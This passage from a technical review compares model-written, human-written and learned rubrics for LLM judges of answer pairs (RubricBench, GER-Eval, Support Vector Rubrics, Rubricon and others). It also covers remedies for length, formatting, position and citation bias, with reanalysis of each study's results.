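PlanJudge's combined plans beat the plans that judges wrote alone, which suggests that models leave something out when they plan without guidance. Two projects from early 2026 examined the criteria themselves. RubricBench compares model-written rubrics with expert-written ones for the same questions, and GER-Eval separates writing criteria from applying them.

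On RubricBench, good judges pick the right answer 55 to 60% of the time with their own rubrics and about 85% with human-written ones. Of several later methods designed to close that gap, one nearly does, but it is trained on tens of thousands of human preferences, and its gains don't seem to come from reduced bias.

### Building RubricBench

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, collected 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets in which people had already chosen the better one. Most pairs in those datasets are easy, so the researchers kept a pair only if it met at least one of three conditions:

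- **Demanding question.** The user asks for several things, some of them unstated. An explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents should avoid jargon, for example, even if the user doesn't say so.
- **Attractive loser.** The worse answer is at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, has better formatting, or sounds more confident or professional.
- **Faulty reasoning.** When AI judges write out an evaluation, it contains at least two kinds of error, such as an invented step or a forgotten instruction.

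Nine experts then wrote the human rubrics, each a list of 2 to 10 yes/no checks. Two experts worked on each question separately, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. The experts wrote from the question alone, so the rubrics are response-blind, although the team later tested some of them on answers from other models. ACL published the paper in July 2026 with the first two authors in the opposite order, so some later work cites it as Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *RubricBench*.

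### Accuracy with no rubric, the judge's own and a human one

Each judge chose between the answers under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the question, and with the human rubric. For the main comparison, the judges wrote and applied their rubrics with prompts based on OpenRubrics, an earlier project on generating rubrics. The prompts warned against position and length bias whether or not they included a rubric. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

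| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

DeepSeek gained 19 points from using its own rubric and GPT-4o-mini gained 6.5, but the other five judges gained only 1.6 to 4.4. Every judge gained another 22 to 28 points when the human rubric replaced its own.

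The two largest gains from self-written rubrics started well below the 50% that random guessing would score. From such a low start, even a useless rubric can raise accuracy by making the judge less predictable. Suppose a judge with accuracy *a* decides a share *p* of the pairs by tossing a coin:

new accuracy = a + p × (50% − a)

GPT-4o-mini would rise from 40.2% to 46.7% if its rubrics simply made two thirds of its verdicts random. Random verdicts can't explain DeepSeek's result of 57.8%, because it is better than chance.

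The gain for GPT-4o-mini also did not appear in a second study. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) reran RubricBench with a different prompt for writing rubrics. GPT-4o-mini scored 56.1% without a rubric and 51.8% with its own. Self-written rubrics raised the scores of two of the five judges and lowered those of the other three. The average was 57.4% without a rubric and 57.3% with one.

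GPT-4o-mini's scores when judging without a rubric differ by 16 points between the two papers, which is strange because the prompts are almost identical. Position bias may be part of the reason, since neither paper reports results with the answers in both orders.

### Results by domain

The table breaks down Zhang and colleagues' results for two judges. They don't give a breakdown for Gemini without a rubric.

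| Domain (share of pairs) | DeepSeek, no rubric | DeepSeek, own | DeepSeek, human | Gemini 3 Flash, own | Gemini 3 Flash, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (36.5%) | 26.5 | 61.3 | 79.7 | 54.4 | 82.1 |
| Code (23.9%) | 46.9 | 58.7 | 92.6 | 59.0 | 88.2 |
| Science and math (23.8%) | 56.0 | 55.6 | 89.2 | 65.2 | 84.4 |
| Instruction following (8.8%) | 32.3 | 62.9 | 71.0 | 74.2 | 85.5 |
| Safety (7.0%) | 33.8 | 31.3 | 95.0 | 25.3 | 91.3 |

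About two thirds of DeepSeek's gain from its own rubrics came from chat. Without a rubric, it chose the losing answer in nearly three out of four chat pairs, as a judge biased toward attractive answers would. On science and math, its own rubrics made no difference, while human-written rubrics added more than 30 points. This may be because experts could include the correct result, or a step towards it, in their checks.

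The gap between model-written and human rubrics is widest on safety. Gemini scored 25 to 29% with three different methods of writing its own rubrics, and 89 to 91% with human rubrics. The prompt is probably part of the cause, because the model is instructed to find every directive in the user's message and check that the answer follows it. For a harmful request, this produces a rubric that rewards compliance and fails a refusal. In one pair, the user asks for a detailed description of a real singer's headless body. The human rubric requires a refusal, but the model's rubric requires the details.

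Sun and colleagues' prompt also asks for likely failures, and Gemini scored 50.0% on safety with it. That is still no better than guessing, and the safety domain has only about 80 pairs. Safety accounts for less than 5 points of the 27-point gap between Gemini's scores with its own rubrics and with human ones, so most of the gap comes from other domains.

### What the models leave out

Zhang and colleagues compared rubrics from five automatic methods with the human rubrics, check by check. The automatic rubrics included only 26 to 54% of the human checks, and 54 to 76% of their own checks matched none of the human ones.

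The paper calls the unmatched checks hallucinations, which is too harsh. Two checks matched only if they would accept and reject practically the same answers, so a sensible check that the experts had left out counted as a hallucination. In a separate test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each check was and gave the lowest rating to 17.9% of the model-written checks and 10.1% of the human-written ones. Irrelevant checks are therefore more common in model-written rubrics, but most checks are at least loosely connected to the request.

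The missing checks seem to matter more. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with two checks drawn at random from each human rubric, about 17 points more than with its own full rubric. With eight checks, it scored 85.3%. Generating more rubrics didn't supply the missing checks, since GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four self-written rubrics to 46.8% with 32. Revising a rubric twice changed accuracy by at most one point.

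Models also set the wrong priorities. Claude rated 13.7% of model-written checks as strict and unnecessary, compared with 8.4% of human-written ones.

A rubric that misses an unstated requirement can reverse the verdict. In one example, a user writes "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. One answer asks for the rate, and the other assumes 3% and calculates a total. The human-written rubric requires the answer to notice the missing rate, ask for it and avoid calculating from a guess. The model-written rubric checks whether the calculation is correct, so the answer that asks for the rate fails because it has no number.

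The human rubric is reasonable, but so is one that accepts an estimate with a clearly stated assumption, which some users would prefer here. Some of the criteria that models miss may reflect the experts' view of how cautious a chatbot should be, which a model can't work out from the question alone.

### Errors that remain with a good rubric

Even with human rubrics, the better judges were wrong on about 15% of pairs. To see how much of this error came from applying the rubrics badly, Zhang and colleagues had people and Gemini judge 100 random pairs using the same rubrics.

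| Who judges | With human rubrics (%) | With Gemini's rubrics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 61 |
| Gemini | 83 | 54 |

People scored 9 points higher than Gemini when both used the human-written rubrics. They still made mistakes on 8% of pairs, which suggests that roughly half of Gemini's errors came from debatable pairs or imperfect rubrics. People scored only 61% with Gemini's rubrics, so good judgment couldn't make up for a bad rubric. The study didn't include people judging without a rubric, so it doesn't show how much the human-written rubrics helped them.

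Judges often noticed that an answer failed an essential check and then chose it anyway. In one coding task, the rubric required a complete replacement for a function. The judge wrote that answer B didn't provide one, but preferred B for its better explanation. Another judge counted how many checks each answer passed, although some checks mattered far more than others. When both answers passed every check, a judge made up an extra criterion to break the tie.

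The human rubrics are lists of checks, without weights or a rule for ties. Zhang and colleagues suggest marking some checks as essential, which might prevent a few of these errors.

### GER-Eval: writing criteria and applying them

*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3, Mixtral and Qwen2.5 on 50 items from each of four datasets. In its method, GER-Eval, a model first writes criteria for a whole type of task, each with a name, a description and a scale. In a separate step, a model scores individual answers on those criteria.

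The models wrote five to eight criteria per task, most of them general. "Relevance" came up 55 times across the 60 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, followed by coherence, accuracy and engagement. Depending on the model, 67 to 92% of the criteria written from the task description alone matched one that people had used for the dataset. This doesn't contradict RubricBench, because "coherence" is much easier to think of than a check for a missing interest rate. The GER-Eval figure also counts how many of the model's criteria match human ones, which doesn't show which human criteria the model missed.

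To test consistency, the researchers had each model score the same answers twice, with and without scored examples in the prompt. The table gives the share of scores that stayed the same, averaged here over the five models. The last column gives the range of correlations with human scores, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship.

| Dataset | What the judge scores | Same score, own criteria (%) | Same score, human criteria (%) | Correlation with people, human criteria |
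|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR | Replies in casual conversation | 76 | 85 | 0.77 to 0.82 |
| HelpSteer2 | Chatbot answers | 75 | 78 | 0.31 to 0.65 |
| SummEval | News summaries | 63 | 60 | 0.24 to 0.58 |
| SumPubMed | Summaries of biomedical papers | 64 | 60 | −0.09 to 0.30 |

The averages over all four datasets are 69% for the models' own criteria and 71% for the human ones, which doesn't support Siro and colleagues' conclusion that models interpret their own criteria better. The study also can't show whether a model's own criteria bring its scores closer to people's, because it has human scores only for the human criteria.

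The researchers also had other models score with the criteria that GPT-4o and Llama wrote. When the models used Llama's criteria on casual conversation, Llama's scores correlated with the others' at 0.67 to 0.90. The models agreed less when they used GPT-4o's criteria for humor, creativity and politeness, with correlations as low as 0.20. On the biomedical summaries, correlations for both sets of criteria ranged from −0.19 to 0.45, so the models hardly agreed on which summaries were accurate or complete.

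Criteria written by people didn't solve that problem. For biomedical summaries, agreement among all the models, where 1 is perfect, was 0.10 to 0.31 with human-written criteria and −0.02 to 0.19 with model-written ones. A judge that can't tell whether a medical summary is correct won't score it reliably with either kind of criteria.

### Support Vector Rubrics: learning from known winners

Sun and colleagues think self-written rubrics fail because they describe good answers in general. Two competing answers are usually both clear and mostly complete, so a useful criterion has to distinguish between them. Their method, Support Vector Rubrics, builds a collection of such criteria from 36,591 pairs in HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences.

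1. A model sees a question with the better and the worse answer marked, and proposes criteria that only the better one meets, or that it meets more fully.
2. The program merges similar criteria into a shared bank. It then learns how much weight each criterion deserves and which criteria suit which questions.
3. It finds the pairs that the bank still gets wrong or barely gets right. These are the "support pairs" of the name, which comes from a classic method for drawing a boundary between two groups.
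4. For each of these pairs, a model writes a new answer that looks plausible but is worse than the winner. The program looks for criteria that catch it and deletes redundant ones.

After three rounds, the bank holds 1,024 criteria. To judge a new pair of answers, the program chooses six criteria using only the question, and the judge compares them on each criterion.

margin = sum over the criteria of (fit with the question × weight × result)

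The result is +1 if only answer A passes the criterion, −1 if only B passes, and 0 if both or neither do. The judge also has to name the better answer on each criterion, which adds 0.25 for A or subtracts 0.25 for B. A wins if the margin is positive.

In an invented example with three criteria, fit times weight is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Only A passes the first, both pass the second but B is slightly better, and only B passes the third. The margin is 0.5 × 1.25 − 0.3 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 1.25 = +0.3, so A wins even though B did better on two of the three criteria. Counting the criteria each one passed would have produced a tie.

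With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the method scored 82.8% on RubricBench, compared with 59.0% for the judge's own rubrics and 83.1% for human ones. The same bank also worked with four other judges, and the average across all five was 80.6%. The method still trailed human rubrics on safety, at 83.8% compared with 92.5%, and only 33 criteria in the bank deal with safety.

Learned weights seem to matter a great deal, since giving all six criteria equal weight cut accuracy to 64.3%. Replacing step 1 with an ordinary question about what makes a good answer cut it only to 73.5%, still far above the accuracy of self-written rubrics.

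The bank matches the human rubrics' score but gets different pairs right. The two disagreed on 27% of pairs, and each was right in about half of those cases. One difference is that the bank has no criterion for whether an answer did the task at all. When a user asked for a polished version of a personal statement, the bank's criteria favored a neat list of suggestions over the rewritten text.

Some evidence also suggests that the bank has partly learned what wins in this kind of dataset. HelpSteer3 also supplied some of RubricBench's pairs. The researchers removed training examples that shared long runs of words with the test sets, but the remaining examples still reflect the preferences recorded in HelpSteer3. Using a single criterion per question was enough to reach 81.5%.

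Sun and colleagues take this to mean that one decisive point often settles a hard pair. However, nearly half the questions are about code or science, and only 34 of the program's roughly 45,700 selections were criteria classed under those fields. The decisive criterion was therefore usually a broad one.

### Rubricon and RubricDuo

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, try to improve rubrics without human preferences. Their method needs example answers to the same question, five from a strong model and three from a weak one. It assumes that the strong model's answers are usually better, and measures each criterion by its edge:

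edge = share of strong answers that pass − share of weak answers that pass

Rubricon drafts five rubrics and keeps the one with the highest average edge. It then adds criteria in several ways. In one, it writes an answer that meets every criterion so far, has a separate reviewer find what is missing, and turns the omission into a new criterion. Finally, it deletes criteria that weak answers meet clearly more often than strong ones, and criteria that an evasive answer could meet.

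Rubricon deleted the rule that an answer must not call over-the-counter medicine adequate for a friend who can't breathe after eating peanuts. It did so because an answer that gave no advice would pass. Rubricon can then repeat the adding and deleting on the revised rules.

Tkachenko and colleagues used four benchmarks with expert rubrics to check whether Rubricon ranked answers from eight models in the same order as the experts' criteria did. The average correlation was 0.364 for the chosen draft and 0.428 after two rounds of changes, compared with 0.393 for the best competing method.

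On RubricBench, Rubricon chose the right answer in 59.8% of the comparisons with a clear difference in score, which made up about half of the total. A general-purpose agent left to design its own procedure scored 59.3% on the same measure, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The edge may not help much on pairs like these. Answers from a strong model are probably longer and better organized than those from a weak one, so a criterion that rewards appearance could also have a high edge. The researchers didn't test for this.

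RubricDuo reuses human rubrics from other questions. Deng, Huang and Zhao (2026) point out in *From Cases to Criteria* that questions on similar topics don't always need similar checks. If a user wants a hotel for two nights within $300, taxes and fees included, the rubric needs a check for hidden charges. The rubric for another hotel question may not have one, but one for a restaurant booking might. RubricDuo therefore groups old criteria by the requirement they test, drafts a rubric from the relevant groups, and refines each check using related examples.

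Deng and colleagues drew on 917 of RubricBench's human rubrics and tested RubricDuo on 230 other questions. Accuracy was 47.1% with rubrics written from the question alone, about the same as with no rubric, and 53.3% with RubricDuo. Accuracy with human rubrics was almost 22 points higher than with RubricDuo.

None of these methods uses the two answers being judged to choose the criteria, but they differ in what they need.

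| Source of the criteria | Response-blind? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-written rubric | Yes | Only the question |
| Human rubric | Yes | Experts for every question |
| GER-Eval | Yes, except in one version that shows a good and a bad answer | A description of the task |
| Support Vector Rubrics | Yes when judging, but the criteria come from earlier answers | Thousands of pairs with known winners |
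| Rubricon | No | Example answers to the same question from two models |
| RubricDuo | Yes | Human rubrics for other questions |

Only Support Vector Rubrics came close to the human rubrics on RubricBench, and it is the only one of the three newer methods that learns directly from people's choices between answers. The studies used different judges and scoring rules, so this is only a rough comparison. Still, the result fits the idea that models mainly lack information about what people care about and can't get it by thinking longer about the question.

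### Higher accuracy without less bias

Higher accuracy on RubricBench doesn't necessarily mean lower bias. The benchmark includes many attractive losing answers, but a pair could also enter it because the question was demanding or because judges reasoned badly about the pair. Zhang and colleagues don't report separate scores for pairs in which the losing answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, so the gain from human rubrics may come largely from pairs on which the judge lacked the right criteria.

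Some pairs were chosen because the worse answer is long or well formatted. A judge could also improve on these pairs by learning to dislike such answers, as with BiasBench's length pairs. Some criteria in the Support Vector Rubrics bank could encourage this, such as one against adding material that the user didn't request. Others favor good presentation, and 118 of the 159 criteria for code concern its format.

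RM-Bench is a better check because the more elaborate answer is right in its easy comparisons and wrong in its hard ones. Sun and colleagues report these scores for GPT-OSS-120B, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Criteria | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9 | 91.1 | 81.8 | 12.1 |
| Self-written | 79.2 | 72.5 | 68.1 | 11.1 |
| Support Vector Rubrics | 96.2 | 94.6 | 83.9 | 12.3 |

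The bank raised this judge's accuracy on RubricBench by almost 28 points, but the gap between easy and hard comparisons on RM-Bench stayed the same. These results don't suggest that the judge began to favor elaborate answers less or to penalize them.

Self-written rubrics narrowed the accuracy gap between easy and hard comparisons by one point, but only because accuracy fell on both and fell more on the easy ones. PlanJudge's self-written plans did not lower accuracy on RewardBench. One difference is that those plans could include a worked answer, while Sun and colleagues told the model not to reveal its guess when the question had a definite answer.

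Human rubrics might do better on RM-Bench, since they gave every judge in Zhang and colleagues' study its largest gains on RubricBench. But RM-Bench has no human rubrics, so nobody has measured whether they make a judge less sensitive to style or only better informed about the question.

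## A fixed five-criterion rubric compared with other remedies

Having experts write a rubric for every question is expensive. Using one short rubric for all questions is cheaper and adds only a few lines to the prompt. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared such a rubric with other simple remedies on five judges. The rubric alone hardly changed how often the judges agreed with people. Combining it with step-by-step reasoning and order swapping clearly helped two judges and probably a third, but the combined prompt also shifted four of the five towards preferring longer answers.

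### Five prompts and five judges

The judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B. Soumik tested nine remedies in all, and these five prompts matter most here:

- **Plain.** The judge gives a verdict (A, B or tie) with a short reason.
- **Rubric.** The judge gives scores from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, then names a winner.
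- **Step by step.** The judge analyzes the answers in writing before its verdict, without a rubric.
- **Order swap.** The judge sees the pair in both orders, and the result is a tie if its verdicts disagree.
- **Merged.** The judge uses the rubric and step-by-step reasoning in one prompt, in both orders, with the same rule for ties.

The rubric is the simplest kind of hand-written plan, using the same five criteria for a poem as for a proof. The program records the judge's stated verdict without adding up the scores, so a judge can score answer B higher and still pick A.

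The experiments ran from April to June 2025, and newer models have since replaced all five judges. In tests that Lukassen and colleagues ran in October 2026, current judges depended much less on order than GPT-4o did and marked down repetitive padding more. The differences between Soumik's prompts are therefore more useful today than the exact scores.

### Agreement with people

Soumik ran every prompt on the same 400 MT-Bench pairs. People had called 97 of them ties, and a verdict counts as right only if it matches the human label exactly, so a judge that never calls a tie can score at most 75.8%. The table gives percentage agreement, calculated from the paper's corrected verdict counts and chance-adjusted agreement scores.

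| Judge | Plain | Rubric | Step by step | Order swap | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 65.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 58.8 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 66.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 68.0 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 68.2 | 71.0 |

The rubric changed agreement by −1.0 to +2.2 points, and none of the gains was statistically significant. With 400 pairs, the study could reliably detect only improvements of about 4 to 5 points, so a small benefit is still possible. On average, the rubric added 1 point, reasoning and swapping added about 2 each, and the merged prompt added almost 5.

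The merged prompt's gains for Claude and Gemini Flash remain significant after a correction for 20 comparisons. Llama's gain is significant only without the correction. Soumik's headline finding is that, with the merged prompt, Gemini Flash was more accurate than Claude and cost about $0.001 per evaluation, compared with $0.015 for Claude. The accuracy gap is only six pairs, so it is safer to call them equally accurate, but Flash is still better value.

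Order swapping did better than the rubric for four judges. Swapping can turn a win into a tie but can't change which answer wins, so most of its gain must come from close pairs that people had also called ties, rather than from better choices of winner. Gemini Flash, for example, gave 17 ties with the plain prompt and 51 with the swap.

A fixed rubric also lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 58.5% on 200 pairs from LLMBar, the benchmark with many attractive wrong answers. This net loss of 16 pairs would be statistically significant unless the rubric changed more than 66 verdicts. High marks for clarity, completeness and depth probably outweighed a failure to answer the question, as with the *ReIFE* method that judged each aspect separately.

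### Longer answers

Agreement with people doesn't show whether a judge is less biased, so Soumik also built pairs of answers in which neither should win. The pairs cover 50 questions, ten each on mathematics, coding, creative writing, facts and following instructions.

For each length pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a base answer, averaging 64 words, and an expanded version, averaging 178. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" version was shorter than the base answer, so the corrected scores are based on which answer is actually longer. An earlier version of the paper reported that all five judges preferred shorter answers. That claim remains in parts of the current text, but the corrected table shows a quite different result.

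The scores below are signed bias scores with the longer answer as the target.

| Judge | Plain | Step by step | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |

The preference for longer answers rose with the merged prompt in every judge except Gemini Pro. This is surprising because the merged prompt turns any disagreement between the two orders into a tie, which should move the scores towards zero.

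Step-by-step reasoning without the rubric produced most of the rise in the average score, which was 0.18 with the plain prompt, 0.30 with reasoning alone and 0.33 with the merged prompt. For GPT-4o, reasoning accounts for nearly all of the increase. The rubric may also have contributed, because two of its five criteria are "completeness" and "depth", and an answer almost three times as long will usually look better on both. It is a better explanation for Llama, whose score barely moved with reasoning alone and then rose by another 0.10 with the merged prompt.

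A judge reasoning freely may come up with completeness and depth on its own, since both are common in the criteria that models write. The rubric would then add little.

A length score for the rubric alone would help settle this, but the paper doesn't report one. Soumik's public release is meant to include every verdict for all nine remedies, so calculating the score may not require new runs.

The sample is also small. Changing one verdict from a tie to the longer answer adds 0.02 to a score, and changing one from the shorter answer to the longer adds 0.04. Gemini Flash's rise of 0.12 could come from as few as three changed verdicts. GPT-4o's rise of 0.32 requires at least eight, which is harder to attribute to chance. Some of these pairs may also not deserve a tie, because the added text may be useful to a reader.

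As a control, Soumik cut 25 long, high-quality answers to about 40% of their length and paired them with the originals. With the plain prompt, the judges preferred the complete answer in 88 to 100% of pairs. Soumik takes this as a sign that they can tell quality from length, but a judge that always picked the longer answer would choose the complete one every time. The control is informative for Claude and GPT-4o, which had almost no preference on the expanded pairs but still chose the complete answers here. We learn little from it about Llama or the two Gemini models.

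### Position and style

To measure position bias, Soumik showed the judges two identical answers. No judge's bias score exceeded 0.04, and Soumik calls position bias negligible. However, judges can easily recognize identical answers as a tie, and reversals in opposite directions cancel out in a signed score.

The MT-Bench results suggest order still mattered on real pairs. Swapping the order added 33 to 69 ties per judge, so the two verdicts disagreed on at least 8 to 18% of pairs, though some of these disagreements are random.

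Style had a much larger effect. Each style pair presents the same content twice, once with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, and once as plain prose. Soumik's first set always showed the formatted answer first, so a revision added a copy of each pair in the opposite order. The table gives the preference for the formatted answer under the plain prompt, averaged over both orders.

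| Judge | All questions | Mathematics | Coding | Facts | Instructions | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.85 | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | +0.90 | +1.00 | +0.50 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.40 | +0.70 | +0.55 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.15 | +0.40 | +0.35 | −0.45 |

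GPT-4o looks almost neutral overall because its preferences cancel out. It favored formatted answers to factual questions and plain prose in creative writing, so a single average can make a judge look fairer than it is. Each topic has only ten pairs, though, so the evidence for these preferences is limited.

Headings and lists may make a technical answer easier to read, so a preference for them isn't necessarily a bias. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions of 30 answers. They picked the formatted version 57% of the time. Four of the judges picked it 73 to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o picked it 53% of the time.

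This is useful evidence, but the human sample was only two people, and they agreed on only 53% of pairs. One of them also knew what the test was for, and shuffling the answers couldn't hide which answer had headings.

For technical questions, Soumik recommends putting all answers into the same format before judging, which removes formatting differences instead of relying on the judge to ignore them. A criterion such as "clarity" doesn't tell the judge to ignore formatting, and may encourage it to reward headings.

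### Built-in reasoning

A reasoning model might do as well without a plan. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three small Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. The weights stay the same, so the comparison is cleaner than one between two different models.

The researchers tried several remedies with reasoning off, including a separate hand-written rubric for each part of RewardBench and a reference answer from the stronger model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-4B, in per cent. The last column gives the average computation relative to the plain prompt.

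| Qwen3-4B judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| Seven solved examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
| Built-in reasoning | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

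Built-in reasoning produced about twice as large a gain as the rubric. Most of the difference came from mathematics and code, where the judge can work out the solution and check both answers against it. A rubric didn't help much there, but a reference answer did.

The rubric did better on safety, because a judge can't work out a company's refusal policy by reasoning more. The safety rubrics explained what a good refusal looks like and warned against refusing harmless requests. Jayarao and colleagues say that rubrics did better on safety at every model size, but in their table the smallest model scored 44.0% with the rubric and 47.8% without it. That model may have been too weak to apply the rubric.

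Reasoning also made Qwen3-4B's verdicts steadier. Its flip rate fell from 16.6% to 8.7%, again mostly on mathematics and code. When another model lengthened the worse answer, the judge's consistency score was 73.9% without reasoning and 83.5% with it. The researchers didn't run these bias tests with the rubric, so the results don't establish whether reasoning or the rubric reduces bias more.

This seems to contradict the PlanJudge paper, where reasoning models did worse than ordinary ones on attractive wrong answers. The test pairs probably explain part of the difference. Jayarao and colleagues measured length bias only on questions with checkable answers, where a reasoning judge can find the mistake behind the extra text. Many wrong answers in BiasBench contain no such mistake and are wrong because they are too long or don't do what the user asked.

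The conflict is also smaller than it looks, because the newer Qwen3 reasoning models were only slightly behind their counterparts in the PlanJudge study. Reasoning can therefore replace a plan when the judge can solve the problem, but it is a weaker substitute when the hard part is knowing what the user or developer wants.

### Checking the verdict with a second model

The remedies discussed so far act before the judge reaches a verdict. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model, the Reasoning-based Bias Detector, to look for signs of bias after the judge has decided.

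1. The judge compares the answers as usual.
2. The detector reads the question, the answers and the verdict. It writes an analysis and says whether the verdict looks biased.
3. If it does, the judge reads the analysis and decides again. The program can repeat this until the detector is satisfied or a limit is reached.

The researchers trained the detector on pairs that each came in two versions, a normal one and one containing something that might mislead a judge. They counted a verdict as biased if the judge was right on the normal version and wrong on the misleading one. A larger model wrote explanations for these cases, and the researchers kept about 1,670 that reached the correct conclusion.

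The 8B detector raised accuracy on the misleading length pairs by an average of 37 points across eight judges. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 71.6% to 91.2%. A simple instruction to avoid bias helped much less. It raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on these pairs from 56.2% to 57.6%, while the detector raised it to 94.0%.

These length pairs are unusual, though, because they are mathematics problems in which the right answer is just a number and the wrong one includes full working. As with BiasBench's length pairs, a judge could score well by simply preferring short answers.

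The results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest that something like this happened. With the detector, the model was right on 92% of the pairs in which the correct answer was a bare number, but it was right on both versions of the pair only 44% of the time. In 48% of pairs, it chose the correct answer when that answer was a bare number but not when it included working, even though working should make a correct answer easier to recognize.

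The results were more modest on factual questions, which the detector hadn't trained on. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy rose from 71.2% to 79.6% with the 8B detector and to 88.2% with a 14B one.

### Letting the judge check itself

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (October 2026) tried the same idea without a trained detector. In their method, self-debiasing, the judge critiques its own verdict and then decides again. They compared this with using the detector and with warning the judge about the bias before it decides.

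The judges were Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B, which are much newer than the judges in the detector study. Each bias was tested on 500 pairs or questions. The table gives the three judges' average accuracy in per cent, except in the position row, which gives the share of pairs on which the verdict stayed the same after the order of the answers was swapped.

| What might mislead the judge | Standard prompt | Warning before | Detector after | Self-check after |
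|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 88.5 | 88.3 | 94.8 | 95.3 |
| Position | 83.7 | 85.3 | 72.9 | 85.9 |
| Formatting | 94.7 | 94.1 | 92.5 | 97.1 |
| Fake citations | 67.0 | 82.7 | 73.5 | 77.5 |
| Confident wording | 94.7 | 97.1 | 94.0 | 97.3 |
| Emotional tone | 83.8 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 87.2 |
| Claim that most people prefer the wrong answer | 91.3 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 95.5 |

The self-check improved 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. The warning was much less reliable against length and formatting, where average accuracy fell slightly. The length warning did not help the judges ignore length, even though it resembles a short hand-written plan and gives them a clear rule to look only at whether the final answer is correct.

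Yin and colleagues stress that the detector does badly on biases it wasn't trained on. It lowered accuracy in five of the nine combinations that involved formatting, citations or confident wording. But its worst failure was on position bias, which it was trained on. When the order of the two answers was swapped, Gemma kept the same verdict on 83.7% of pairs with the standard prompt but only 60.4% with the detector.

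The tests of length, formatting, citations and confidence all share a weakness, because a judge could score higher just by distrusting the more impressive answer. For formatting, citations and confidence, the researchers also made the right answer look worse. The formatting test uses mathematics problems with a definite answer, so a score of about 95% on it is compatible with the strong style preferences in Soumik's study, where the answers differed only in style.

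The self-check prompt also named the bias being tested, which an evaluator may not know in advance. Yin and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 with a general request to look for any bias. On the length test, accuracy was 94.0% with the standard prompt, 94.8% with the general check and 98.6% when the prompt named length bias. These results don't support their conclusion that the general check works nearly as well. Listing all seven biases in the prompt gave 97.8%, so a list seems better than the general check for someone who doesn't know which bias to expect.

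Small differences in these tables may be noise. In three runs of what appears to be the same self-check, Claude's consistency on position was 91.2%, 91.8% and 92.6%. To test whether the judge is more lenient toward its own verdict, the researchers also told it that another model had made the decision, which changed the results by at most 0.8 points.

Fake citations are the one case where a warning beforehand clearly worked better than a self-check afterward. Of the 106 pairs Claude got wrong with the standard prompt, the warning corrected 62 and the self-check 28. In one pair, the question was what link Andrew Wakefield's discredited paper on autism confirmed. One answer hesitantly said that there is no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and the other stated that Wakefield documented one. Claude picked the second. In its self-check, it correctly noted that the paper was fraudulent,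 but it kept its wrong verdict because it judged the second answer more relevant to the question and so found no bias.

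## Co-Eval and the study of self-preference: do criteria stop a judge favouring its own answers?

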